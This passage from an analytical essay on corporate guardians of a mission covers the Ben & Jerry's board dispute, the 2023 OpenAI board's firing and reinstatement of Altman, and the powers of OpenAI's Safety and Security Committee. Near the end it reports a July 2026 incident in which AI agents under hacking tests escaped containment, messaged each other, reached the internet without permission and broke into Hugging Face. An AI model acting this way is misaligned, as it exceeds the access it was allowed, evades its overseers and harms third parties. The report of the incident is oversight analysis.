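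The board sued Unilever in July 2022 to challenge the transfer, and settled that December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million each for human rights groups that Mittal would choose with Unilever's reasonable consent. Under a later amendment, it also promised to spend $2 million a year for at least ten years on Palestinian almonds or the farmers who grow them. The promises total at least $25 million. Fried and Reiter think the directors extracted this money by being a nuisance, but a supporter of the board could fairly call it a partial win for the cause.

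The dispute resumed when Unilever rejected the groups that Mittal picked, and in March 2024 an arbitrator found the refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, claiming that Unilever had blocked donations, withheld the almond money and censored the company's statements about Gaza. Unilever denied the claims.

### What the decision cost Unilever

Fried and Reiter write that Unilever's market value fell by almost $10 billion around the announcement. That is roughly consistent with the share price, which fell by as much as 6% when the company was worth about $150 billion. The cause is much less clear, because Unilever published disappointing results the same week, and the headline of the news report they cite for the fall attributes it to rising commodity prices.

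Gioino (2026), in *Harvard Law*, gives larger numbers: a drop of 8% in the first week, more than a fifth over six months, and $20 to $26 billion in the months after the boycott. These are not very consistent, since a fifth of $150 billion is $30 billion. They also cover a long period in which many other things happened to Unilever, and Gioino does not separate out their effects.

An event study would give a better estimate. A researcher would estimate how Unilever's shares normally move with the market and with similar companies, then measure the unexplained part of the fall in the days between the announcement and the results. If rising costs accounted for four of the six percentage points, for instance, the licence decision would have cost at most about $3 billion. Neither Fried and Reiter nor Gioino makes this estimate. The share sales by pension funds do not show how much the decision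 cost either. New York's fund held $111 million of Unilever's stock, less than a tenth of one per cent of the company.

Unilever's chief executive, Alan Jope, announced his retirement in September 2022, and Fried and Reiter count this among the consequences. They also cite a report that linked his exit to a failed deal with the drug company GSK and to Nelson Peltz, an investor known for pushing companies to change, joining Unilever's board. Peltz had told Jope to end the boycott, so the licence decision may have played some part. The decision clearly brought Unilever lawsuits, political attacks and a great deal of distraction, though I would not put a dollar figure on the harm.

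### How the owner took the board back

In March 2024 Unilever announced that it would spin off its ice cream brands, and in December 2025 they became a separate listed firm, the Magnum Ice Cream Company. As the split went through, Magnum changed Ben & Jerry's bylaws to limit independent directors to nine years, including years already served. That disqualified Mittal and two others. Magnum also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign, leaving only the parent company's two appointees on the board.

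The directors' protection against removal had a gap. Magnum changed the rules about who could serve, without anyone dismissing a director in the way the 2000 agreement restricted. Anyone judging a safety board therefore needs to know who can amend the bylaws, as well as who can vote a director out.

The former directors asked a federal court to undo the changes. In August 2026 Judge Kevin Castel dismissed seven of the ten claims in their lawsuit and part of an eighth (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). Castel held that the merger agreement did not give the independent directors or the company's charitable foundation the right to sue on the company's behalf, including over appointments and removals. The directors may still challenge the new eligibility rules, and their claims over missed payments continue.

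Days later Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. They have decades of combined experience in civil rights, free speech, and environmental and economic justice, according to *Ben & Jerry's adds three board members to boost social mission* (Mirza, 2026). In *Ben & Jerry's legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn* (Wells-Spackman, 2026), Cohen said the company had added them improperly, while a spokeswoman said the appointments followed the merger agreement. The new directors would pass almost any test of progressive belief. But Magnum had reportedly planned to pick a new chair who would then choose the other directors, so it is unclear whether the three would defy Magnum.

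Other disputes continue. Mittal is suing Unilever and Magnum for defamation, and says they vilified her for supporting Palestinian rights. Magnum alleges that she was abusive and discriminatory (Claims Journal, *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture*, 2026). In June 2025, Unilever stopped funding the foundation, which had received about $5 million a year, after a dispute over an audit. In July 2026, Magnum said it was "firmly committed" to that funding (Harvey, *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*, 2026). By December, the foundation was planning to close before the end of the year, and Magnum called the foundation's account a "mischaracterization" (Brady, *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*, 2026).

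Customers do not seem to have punished Magnum. Brady reports that the brand's sales have grown 9% so far this year. In *Long summer boosts sales at Magnum*, Neerman (2026) reports that Magnum's total revenue rose by more than 12% in the third quarter, helped by a long European summer. The weather may explain much of that rise. Still, these figures offer little comfort to a company that hopes its reputation will hold it to a promise.

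### How far the lesson reaches

Two companies gave guardians full protection from investors, and both had a public breakdown. This is striking, but two is a very small sample. Even if only 22% of such companies would eventually fail, two picked at random would both fail about one time in twenty. The arrangement at Ben & Jerry's lasted 21 years before its public breakdown, and many ordinary companies have had a boardroom disaster sooner. Fried told Gioino that a governance structure has to work for the long term, under people less congenial than the current ones. That standard is fair, but Fried and Reiter do not compare guardians with ordinary boards over similar periods.

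The claim that the directors achieved the opposite of their mission also needs qualifying. Without the board, Unilever would presumably have kept renewing Zinger's licence, and the ice cream would have stayed on sale in the territories. The directors lost the chance to stop those sales later. Fried and Reiter also argue that the boycott fell outside the company's historical mission, which concerned issues such as farming and sustainability. If so, the boycott's failure did little harm to the mission that Unilever had agreed to protect. Fried and Reiter avoid a contradiction by judging the directors against the mission "as they saw it", but whether there was double trouble then depends partly on what the directors believed.

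Van den Hoek (2025), in *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers*, saw the same board as a success, finding its formal control "surprisingly resilient" and much more effective than promises in a contract. Magnum has since changed the bylaws, and events have weakened that reading. Van den Hoek also called the story a cautionary tale and argued that the founders sealed the company's fate when they sold it. On that view, guardians can slow an owner down for many years, but a mission is safe only while people who believe in it keep ownership and control.

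Fried and Reiter leave out two well-known companies that might seem to be counterexamples. A charitable trust with self-appointed trustees holds roughly 80% of the votes at Hershey, the American chocolate maker, and chooses all of its directors. The Novo Nordisk Foundation chooses most of the directors of Novo Nordisk, the Danish drug company. Both companies have outside investors, and neither has had a breakdown like Ben & Jerry's. Fried and Reiter's explanation is that the trust and the foundation need their companies to make money, much as investors do, because the Hershey trust exists to fund a school and the Novo foundation exists mostly to fund research and good works.

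Leaving them out is reasonable if the question is what happens when a mission conflicts with profits. But it narrows the thesis, because it implies that self-appointed controllers are dangerous only when their aims conflict with those of investors. A safety promise creates that conflict, though perhaps only occasionally. Most of the laboratory's products would cross no threshold, and its guardians and investors could agree about them for years, as the Ben & Jerry's board and Unilever mostly did.

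Guardians at a single company may also achieve little. Fried and Reiter point out that rivals without guardians will rush to take up any profitable projects that company abandons. In the earlier example, this problem made a worried director lean towards release.

A laboratory could reduce the risk of overreach by giving its mission directors a narrower job than Ben & Jerry's did. Directors who may only block models above a published danger threshold have fewer chances to start an unrelated fight than directors in charge of a company's whole social mission. A court could also more easily tell whether they had stayed within their powers. But they could do nothing about an unforeseen danger that the threshold didn't cover.

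## OpenAI in 2023: a board whose decision did not hold

OpenAI gave its mission directors far more power than Ben & Jerry's did. Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded it as a nonprofit in 2015. Donations fell short, so in 2019 the directors moved the business into a for-profit subsidiary that Microsoft and others could invest in, but the nonprofit's board kept full control. OpenAI's directors could also use the company's money and staff as they chose, which, as Fried and Reiter point out, the Ben & Jerry's directors could not.

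The directors also had the exclusive right to elect and remove one another. They owed their duties to the mission of building safe artificial general intelligence (AGI) for everyone's benefit. OpenAI defines AGI as AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, investors accepted a cap on their profits of up to 100 times their investment, and OpenAI advised them in writing to view the money "in the spirit of a donation". Microsoft committed up to $13 billion but had no seat on the board. Investors could not vote to remove the directors and, as at most nonprofits, had little prospect of stopping them in court.

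### Six directors and the empty seats

Loeber's *A Timeline of the OpenAI Board* reproduces a tax filing that lists ten people who were directors at some point in 2021. One was Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy, a funder with close ties to effective altruism. Effective altruists try to work out how to do the most good, and they often rank catastrophic risks from AI among the most urgent problems. In autumn 2021 Karnofsky left the board and Helen Toner, who had once worked for Open Philanthropy, joined it. Loeber infers that Karnofsky picked her to replace him.

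By July 2023 Reid Hoffman, Shivon Zilis and Will Hurd had also left the board. Lifeboat Foundation's *These Are The People That Fired OpenAI CEO Sam Altman* cites a venture capitalist who thought the board lacked much traditional governance without Hoffman.

Six directors remained. Altman (chief executive), Brockman (chair) and Ilya Sutskever (chief scientist) were co-founders who worked at the company. The outside directors were Toner, by then a researcher at Georgetown University; Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; and Tasha McCauley, a technology executive. Gizmodo's *The Old OpenAI Board* notes that McCauley had ties to effective altruism. Toner and McCauley both came from circles where worry about AI was common. This looks more like the result of connections than of a formal test of belief, but passing a seat from a worried funder to one of its former employees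 could have much the same effect as such a test.

The directors disagreed for months about who should fill the empty seats, according to a news report summarised by the pseudonymous writer Gwern. Sutskever gave sworn evidence in October 2025 for *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit in which Musk, who had left the board in 2018, accused Altman and OpenAI of betraying the nonprofit mission. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, Sutskever says he had considered removing Altman for at least a year, but that it was not feasible until most of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". The departures produced that majority, and four of the six directors eventually voted against Altman. If two of Altman's supporters had filled empty seats first, the same four would have been half of a board of eight, one vote short of a majority.

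Toner's seat was also in doubt. In October 2023 she published a paper suggesting that ChatGPT's launch had pushed rivals to "accelerate or circumvent internal safety and ethics review processes", as CNBC's *Sam Altman's back. Here's who's on the new OpenAI board* recounts. The paper also praised Anthropic. Sutskever thought it close to "obviously inappropriate" for a director, discussed with Altman whether she should leave, and at one point supported the idea. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Field and Lopatto, 2026) reports evidence that Altman told Sutskever another director wanted Toner to resign, and that this director denied having said so. If an ally of Altman had replaced Toner, Altman's critics would have had only three of the six votes.

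### What the directors knew

When *Musk v. Altman* went to trial in California in spring 2026, jurors watched recorded testimony from Toner, McCauley and Mira Murati, OpenAI's chief technology officer in 2023. Toner said she had learned of ChatGPT's launch from screenshots on Twitter. This did not surprise her, because "I was used to the board not being very informed about things" (quoted in live trial coverage by Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026). She concluded that Altman was not motivated to help the board oversee the company. Zilis, then a director, testified that the entire board had voiced extreme concern about the launch. Musk's lawyers also represented Zilis, but her account matches Toner's on this point.

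The directors had other complaints. Field and Lopatto report testimony that Altman had not been entirely candid about his interests in an OpenAI startup fund. McCauley said that people in the company had begun to copy Altman's pattern of lying, and described "a culture of lying and a culture of deceit". When cross-examined about a "toxic culture of lying", Altman denied fostering one or misleading anyone at the company, and said, "I believe I am an honest and trustworthy businessperson", according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

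OpenAI had an internal deployment safety board that reviewed models. Murati testified that Altman falsely told her the legal department thought a new model did not need this review, as Peters (2026) reports in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*. If she is right, a chief executive misreported whether a safety check applied, which a board of directors must know to enforce a safety commitment.

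Sutskever included the episode in a 52-page memo that he wrote after the outside directors asked him for evidence. When a lawyer asked him two years later whether the model, GPT-4 Turbo, had gone through the review, he did not know. Most or all of the memo's screenshots came from Murati. She also told him a claim about Altman's departure from an earlier job, which she had heard from another executive, Brad Lightcap. Sutskever never checked it with Lightcap. He named several colleagues as possible witnesses but could recall no discussion with the other directors about contacting them. When asked why he had not spoken to them himself, he said it had not occurred to him.

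The directors were therefore only partly informed. They had heard serious complaints from two of the company's most senior people, which is more than most boards hear about a chief executive, but they had not tested those complaints well enough to defend them in public. They also depended heavily on Murati, who had not agreed to support them.

### From the vote to the reversal

On Thursday 16 November 2023, Toner, Sutskever, D'Angelo and McCauley signed a document that dismissed Altman and made Murati interim chief executive, according to *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster* (Field, 2026). The board was willing to act, and the signatures of Sutskever, a co-founder, and D'Angelo, a technology executive, make it hard to attribute the vote only to two directors with ties to effective altruism.

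The board's preparation was less thorough. Toner agreed at trial that the directors had not let Altman or Brockman tell their side, looked at their personnel files, or consulted Microsoft or any other investor. Sutskever called the process "rushed" and blamed the board's inexperience. He had deliberately kept the memo from Altman because he expected him to find a way to make the discussions "disappear". A slower inquiry might have been fairer, but the directors might have lost their majority.

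The directors fired Altman by video call at noon on Friday. They also removed Brockman as chair, and he quit the company the same day. Microsoft got a few minutes' notice. In public, the board said only that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board", which had hindered its work, and gave no examples. Legally, the decision took effect at once, and nobody outside the board could reverse it.

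By Saturday, Microsoft and the investment firm Thrive Capital were pressing for Altman's return. Fortune (2023) reported that Lightcap told staff the dismissal was not a response to "malfeasance" or to the company's financial or safety practices. Over the weekend the directors also discussed merging with Anthropic, whose leaders would have taken charge of OpenAI. Toner testified that this was worth considering "among our set of difficult options". Sutskever recalled that he was very unhappy about the idea and that the other directors were much less so. Anthropic raised practical obstacles, and the talks ended almost immediately.

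The merger talks suggest that the board had no settled plan for running the company without Altman. They also exposed a weakness of choosing directors from a small circle of like-minded people. Karnofsky is married to Daniela Amodei, one of Anthropic's leaders, and OpenAI's lawyer later asked Sutskever about each link from Toner to Open Philanthropy to Karnofsky to Anthropic. These links made it easy for the board's opponents to suggest that Toner had acted for a rival, though they don't show that she did.

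The directors' resolve began to weaken when they met the executives, who argued that OpenAI would be destroyed without Altman and that its destruction could not serve its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that destroying the company could serve the mission. Sutskever said in his deposition that he could imagine extreme circumstances in which she would be right, but that his answer at the time was "definitely" no. The four directors had agreed to dismiss Altman, but they seem not to have agreed on how much they would sacrifice to keep him out.

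On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a former head of the streaming site Twitch, and told staff that their decision was "the only path to advance and defend the mission". Murati had already changed sides. Early on Monday she texted Altman that things were going "directionally very bad" and that she hoped Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, could help undo the decision. Toner later said that Murati kept checking which side was winning and didn't realize that her own choice was determining the outcome.

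Microsoft then announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research team, and it offered to take OpenAI's other employees. Nadella told the jury he had feared that they would start a competitor and "just wanted to make sure we could hang onto the band". The offer removed most of the risk from a mass resignation, because employees who threatened to leave could expect to be doing similar work for the same boss soon afterwards.

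More than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the board resigned and Altman returned. Murati signed first, and Sutskever also signed and publicly regretted his part in the dismissal. He had not expected staff "to feel strongly either way". Many employees had money at stake in a pending sale of their shares, but some had other reasons to sign. According to an account on SarkariForms, Rosie Campbell, who worked on preparing for AGI, told the jury she signed because she feared that staff would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she thought would care even less about safety.

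Toner, McCauley and D'Angelo were still three of the four remaining directors, and could in principle have refused to reverse their decision. But they would have controlled a laboratory with hardly any researchers. On Wednesday 22 November the board announced that Altman would return as chief executive and that every director except D'Angelo would leave. Nobody had removed the departing directors. They still had all the legal protections that the Ben & Jerry's directors eventually lost to a change in the bylaws, but those protections did not affect the outcome.

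### The outside review and the verdict

Altman agreed to an investigation when he returned. A committee of the new board, including Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, hired the law firm WilmerHale, which interviewed Sutskever among others. According to OpenAI's March 2024 summary, the dismissal resulted from a breakdown of trust rather than concerns about product safety. The summary also said that the directors had acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required his removal. Altman rejoined the board that month. Sutskever said he knew of no reason to doubt the independence of Taylor or Summers. Zilis testified that her greatest concern about the affair was that the firm had not told the public what really happened. Her complaint has merit because outsiders had to take the conclusion on trust from a board whose members owed their seats to the settlement.

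The 2026 trial produced much more evidence but no ruling on it. On 18 May, a nine-member advisory jury took less than two hours to find unanimously that Musk had sued too late. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers agreed and dismissed the case (Michigan Public, 2026). The finding defeated Musk's main claims, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (Gulf News, 2026). Musk had three years to sue, but the jury found that he knew of OpenAI's restructuring plans as early as 2021, and he did not file until 2024 (Ars Technica, *Elon Musk took too long to sue OpenAI, jury unanimously agrees*, 2026).

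The jurors did not decide whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission or whether Altman had misled the directors. His alleged deception mattered to the case mainly as evidence of his character. The verdict is therefore not evidence for or against the former directors' accusations. PBS reported that Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal.

### Why the decision failed

*Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* treats the episode as a defeat of the mission by the commercial power of employees and Microsoft. That describes how the episode ended well, since the directors had every legal power they needed but lost to people who controlled the company's labour and computers. It is less convincing about how it began, because the directors were not trying to stop a particular model or enforce a published safety threshold.

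Lightcap's memo and the outside review both attributed the dispute to something other than safety. Murati, whose complaints did much to start it, called her concerns "completely management related". However, Lightcap was trying to steady the staff and had not taken part in the decision. According to 93.5 The Lloyd, Sutskever told the jury that Altman's behaviour was "not conducive to any grand goal", and he counted building safe AGI among such goals. Candour and safety are also hard to separate for a board whose job is safety. Directors who cannot believe a chief executive's account of which models need review cannot enforce a promise about reviews, even if there is no dangerous model at the time.

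Poor execution made the reversal easier. Murati testified that the board "had not followed a process that could be trusted". The directors announced a grave accusation without giving an example, and appointed an interim chief executive who had not promised to support them. If Murati had told staff on Friday that her complaints had helped bring about the dismissal, fewer of them might have signed the letter. Toner testified that Murati seemed "totally uninterested" in doing so. But a better explanation might still not have been enough, because Microsoft's offer and the share sale would have given employees the same reasons to want Altman back.

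Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as their second case of guardians who harmed investors and defeated their own purpose. Altman kept his job, his critics lost their seats, and Sutskever and Murati, whom they describe as among the more safety-minded researchers, later left to start rival companies. The first two consequences clearly followed from Altman's dismissal, but the departures are harder to attribute to it. Sutskever resigned in May 2024 and testified that he "had a big new vision" better suited to a new company.

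If the directors had done nothing, Altman might still have ended their majority, more quietly, by filling the vacancies with allies. Fried and Reiter doubt that directors answerable to investors would have caused such a crisis, and they are probably right. But those directors would also have been less likely to challenge a successful chief executive over candour.

The evidence fits a dispute about candour that the directors handled badly and then lost to commercial power. Of the three conditions for enforcing a promise, willingness was the strongest at the start, yet one of the four directors, Sutskever, changed his mind within days. Choosing more committed directors might have prevented that, but it would not have stopped the staff from threatening to leave.

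### The new board

D'Angelo stayed on, and was joined at first by two people with no comparable history in AI safety: Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, who became chair, and Summers, a former US Treasury secretary. The board specialist Greg Lau told Fortune (2023) that the board needed directors "more steeped in AI" and the debate about its future. Microsoft gained the right to send an observer to meetings. The new directors had more experience of large organisations and would probably have handled a dismissal better, but outsiders had less reason to think they would want one.

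The nonprofit had the same legal powers after the crisis as before it, and in December 2023 OpenAI's documents still promised that the mission came before profit. But the promise was less credible, because employees had learned that a joint threat to leave could unseat the board in five days, and any later director considering an unpopular decision would know this too.

The episode is weaker evidence about whether a board could enforce a narrower decision, such as refusing to release one model. Altman's dismissal could hold only if the staff accepted a new leader and kept working. Blocking a release would leave the chief executive, the jobs and most of the shares' value in place, so fewer people would have a reason to revolt. The 2023 board never tried to block a release, and by Toner's account it might not have heard about one in time.

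## OpenAI since 2025: a safety committee with a legal mandate

A committee of OpenAI's nonprofit is now responsible for deciding whether a particular model is safe to release, which the 2023 board never attempted to do. The nonprofit's board set out the powers of this Safety and Security Committee (SSC) in September 2024. A year later, the attorneys general of California and Delaware made those powers a condition of letting OpenAI restructure its business.

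### What the attorneys general obtained

OpenAI originally planned to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, who represents the beneficiaries of Delaware nonprofits, began a review in October 2024. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under pressure from Jennings and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, OpenAI kept the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new public benefit corporation (PBC).

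The California Attorney General's Office's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), signed on 27 October, sets out the terms most fully. Neither side can end it without the other's written consent, and a San Francisco court settles disputes. OpenAI would therefore find the agreement harder to drop than a company policy like the pause pledge Anthropic gave up in February 2026.

The Foundation's board alone appoints the PBC's directors, and it can also remove them. These powers come with a special class of shares, which the board may give up. It must notify California's attorney general 21 days before agreeing to a change of control or to a charter amendment that weakens the shares' rights. The notice gives the attorney general time to go to court but no power to veto the decision.

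On safety and security issues, the PBC's directors must consider only the mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity, not stockholders' financial interests, so the usual PBC balancing rule does not apply. In the earlier release example, this removes V, the money a release would earn. A director must compare the harm the release might do to humanity with the good it might do.

Directors' beliefs then matter even more. The rule forbids releasing a dangerous model for profit, but a director can still vote for release if they sincerely believe that its medical uses outweigh the danger, or if they fear a careless rival.

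The Foundation also has a large financial stake in the PBC, of which it owned 26% after the restructuring. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign critical of the restructuring, estimates that later fundraising may have cut this to about 22%, worth some $190 billion. With a 22% stake, a delay that took 1% off OpenAI's $852 billion valuation would cost the Foundation about $1.9 billion on paper, nearly twice the minimum it planned to spend in a year. Directors will know about that loss, even though the mission-only rule should stop them from taking it into account.

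The mission's wording also matters when directors may consider only the mission. Gioino (2026) reported in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* that OpenAI dropped "safely" from its mission statement when it restructured. But the agreement refers to the mission in the Foundation's certificate of incorporation, which it left unchanged. According to Delaware's summary, that mission includes the safe development and distribution of AGI, so dropping the word probably did not change the legal duty.

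### How a release decision would go

If the laboratory with the dangerous model were OpenAI, the decision would go through several stages under the company's agreements and policies. Outsiders can see only part of each stage.

| Stage | What the agreements or policies provide | What OpenAI has not published |
|---|---|---|
| Staff test the model | An internal Safety Advisory Group judges whether the model crosses a danger threshold and whether its safeguards are good enough | Which results it passes to the SSC |
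| The PBC's board considers the release | Directors weigh only the mission on questions of safety and security | How OpenAI decides what counts as such a question |
| The SSC reviews it | The committee has an "effective approval right" and can demand safeguards or halt the release | The contract that creates this right, and the 2024 resolution that defines the committee's authority |
| The PBC resists | The Foundation's board can replace the PBC's directors | How people who sit on both boards would handle the conflict |

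The committee can halt a release even if the model falls below every threshold in OpenAI's policies, so it could act on a danger that OpenAI did not foresee when writing them.

The unpublished contract could make this power stronger or weaker than it looks. Management has to bring every model to the committee if releases need its approval, but if the committee has only a right to object, it must first find out that there is something to object to. The attorneys general have a right to see the contract, while the public has to rely on their word that it is adequate.

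The committee also depends on the board that created it. The Foundation promised that the SSC would keep its power to halt releases, but the same paragraph of the California agreement requires advance notice of any material change to the committee's authority, which suggests the parties thought such changes might happen. Most of the people who would vote on such a change are directors of the PBC.

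### Two boards, mostly the same people

Nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the PBC's board, so most of the people who are supposed to discipline the PBC's directors are PBC directors themselves. The California agreement requires these nine to take annual training on their separate duties, and the PBC's chief compliance officer helps provide that training.

Not For Private Gain lists commercial ties for six of the nine.

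| Director | Tie to OpenAI or its market |
|---|---|
| Sam Altman | Chief executive; invests in OpenAI's partners and suppliers |
| Bret Taylor, chair of both boards | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Adam D'Angelo | Runs Quora, whose Poe service is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | His investment firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Runs the digital bank Nubank, a customer |
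| Robin Vince | Runs the bank BNY, a customer |

The campaign site *OpenAI Report Card* adds that Altman and D'Angelo own equity in the chip company Cerebras, which won a $20 billion contract from OpenAI about two months after the agreement.

The agreement requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning they do not work for OpenAI and have no relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board decides who qualifies. Altman is the only executive on the board, so if it read the test generously, it could call the other eight directors independent.

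These ties do not all favour quick releases. A bank that buys OpenAI's models wants better ones, but it would also suffer badly if criminals used a model to break into financial systems. Vélez and Vince, who joined both boards in July 2026, might have good reasons to be careful about hacking. Taylor's position is harder to defend, because his company builds its products on the models he helps oversee.

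Zico Kolter, a machine-learning professor who chairs the SSC, sits only on the Foundation's board. The agreement lets him observe every meeting of the PBC's board and its committees, and entitles him to all the information those directors regularly receive, plus any additional safety information they get. He can't vote at those meetings, but he owes no duty to the PBC's stockholders.

### Paul Christiano's appointment

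The agreement also required a second director who would serve only on the Foundation's board, and gave OpenAI a year to find one. On 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline, the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the SSC. He will be a non-voting observer on the PBC's board. (Some press reports, including Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board*, put him on both boards.)

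From 2017 to 2021, Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. He then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and later advised the US government on testing advanced models. He is keeping his government post but in that role will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations.

Christiano's beliefs are unusually easy to check because he published them in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He warns of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" and subjectively estimates the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years. He does not think the industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make the risk acceptable, and he lists slowing development among the things companies can do about it.

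The Foundation gave these views as a reason for choosing Christiano. In its announcement, it praised his willingness to take catastrophic risks seriously and described him as an independent voice on whether the industry's safeguards are adequate. The Foundation was openly screening for ideology as well as expertise. This fits Rogoff's advice to judge appointees by their public record, because Christiano has worked on these dangers for years and would be embarrassed to start ignoring them.

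*OpenAI Report Card* suggests that the appointment was a public relations move, since OpenAI was facing an uproar over the July incident. The timing looks convenient, but OpenAI had to fill a seat by late October anyway, and the agreement allowed it to choose another banker instead of someone who thinks OpenAI's safety work is inadequate. Knowing who proposed him would help show whether management had a say, but the Foundation did not disclose this.

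Christiano wrote that he was not endorsing OpenAI's safety practices by joining, and that people should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results". Outsiders should probably apply this standard to him too. His record is good evidence that he would be willing to stop a release, but he cannot make the rest of the board agree.

Christiano's vote could still settle a close dispute between the two boards. Suppose five of the nine PBC directors want to defy the SSC and four do not. All nine also vote on the Foundation's board, along with Kolter and Christiano. If those two side with the four, they form a majority of six out of eleven, which could remove the five. Before Christiano joined, the same split would have produced a five-five tie. If six PBC directors favour defiance, they have a majority on both boards.

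### The delays Kolter described

In October 2025, Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because he saw no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Kolter later supplied some evidence when he testified in *Musk v. Altman* on 12 May 2026 that the committee had twice "sort of formally requested a delay of models". According to the transcript that Not For Private Gain cites, the committee's requests for more information before a final review had also delayed a model in many other cases. Kolter said that nobody had pushed back when the committee used its authority.

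Kolter's sworn testimony is the best public evidence that a safety committee at a leading AI company can delay a release, and it describes the kind of decision the committee exists to make. But he was describing his own committee, and OpenAI has not published which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. The two requests may also date from before the restructuring.

The lack of resistance is hard to interpret without knowing how much the delays disrupted OpenAI's business. Suppose management would accept any delay that caused minor disruption but fight half of those that caused major disruption. If two requests were both for major delays, management would leave both unopposed only one time in four, so Kolter's testimony would be a good sign. If both were for minor delays, management would always accept them, and the testimony would be no evidence of how it would respond to a six-month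 delay with rivals close behind. The committee might also have asked only when it expected management to agree.

### The July 2026 incident

A few weeks later, OpenAI faced a much harder test from a model it did not intend to release. In July, AI agents in internal tests of hacking ability escaped their closed environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. They also compromised some of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI calls the episode a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

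People inside OpenAI had seen parts of the problem much earlier. The dates below come from OpenAI's account and, for 27 June and 7 July, from Not For Private Gain's reading of OpenAI's disclosures.

| Date | What people at OpenAI knew or did |
|---|---|
| Late May | One team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | Responders linked suspicious activity to the tests but advised that stopping them "was not required" |
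| 5 July | Security staff began responding to an outage that the agents had caused, but their leaders did not know about the message exchange |
| 7 July | OpenAI resumed the tests |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed an attack, without knowing that OpenAI's models were responsible |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the attack to its own agents |
| 21 July | OpenAI disclosed its involvement |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) concludes from OpenAI's technical report that the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. OpenAI's explanation is that the people who later led the response did not recognize the significance of what the first team saw.

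Much less is known about the committee. On 24 July a spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the committee about the earlier escapes, or whether it took part in the decision to resume testing. The committee's part-time directors are unlikely to have known about the agents' messages if the leaders of the security response did not.

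Kolter's right to see whatever the PBC's directors see would have helped only if the news had reached those directors. The SSC's power to block releases did not help either, because the harm happened during testing. It also has authority over development, so it could have insisted on safer testing conditions if it had known that the existing ones were failing.

OpenAI did accept some costly delays afterwards. It locked away the model mainly responsible and postponed large training runs. By 18 August it had paused two weeks of training aimed at deployment and was keeping its largest planned run on hold, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It restarted the large run ten days later. The pauses were also a response to the hacking ability of Astra, its next major model. OpenAI announced them as company decisions, so they show that its leaders were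 willing to slow down after a public embarrassment, but not that the committee could have forced them to.

### Who tells the committee

The agreement obliges the PBC to give the Foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs, free of charge. If the two disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. Under these terms, the SSC could have its own engineers reading test results. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that any employee works for the Foundation on overseeing the PBC, although the Foundation has hired people to make grants. The Foundation may have such staff but not have announced them.

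At the trial, Taylor described the Foundation as a "grantmaking organization" and the PBC as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". Not For Private Gain finds this worrying because he chairs both boards. The remark is less damaging in context, since Taylor was answering a question about whether the Foundation employed safety researchers. The Foundation said in its announcement about Christiano that the SSC governs safety and security practices across all of OpenAI.

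The committee has no staff of its own, so it depends on employees being willing to bring it bad news. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, two of whom had worked on the investigation of the July incident. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to the SSC and two other bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni deny leaking information to the press and say they followed the company's norms. They warn that the dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to speak. This is only their side, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the dismissals, but the fear would be a problem for the committee either way.

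In November, OpenAI brought in four outside organisations (Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce) to examine its models and safeguards from inside the company (*Our first phase of embedded assessments*). Altman had promised outside researchers the same access as employees. Many safety researchers think the programme falls far short of that promise, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Even with restricted access, the assessors could help the SSC a great deal if they reported to it directly, because they do not owe their jobs to the people they assess.

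### A broad promise and a narrower one

The committee also needs a standard to enforce. OpenAI has two, and *Not For Private Gain* describes the newer one as a weaker version of the older one.

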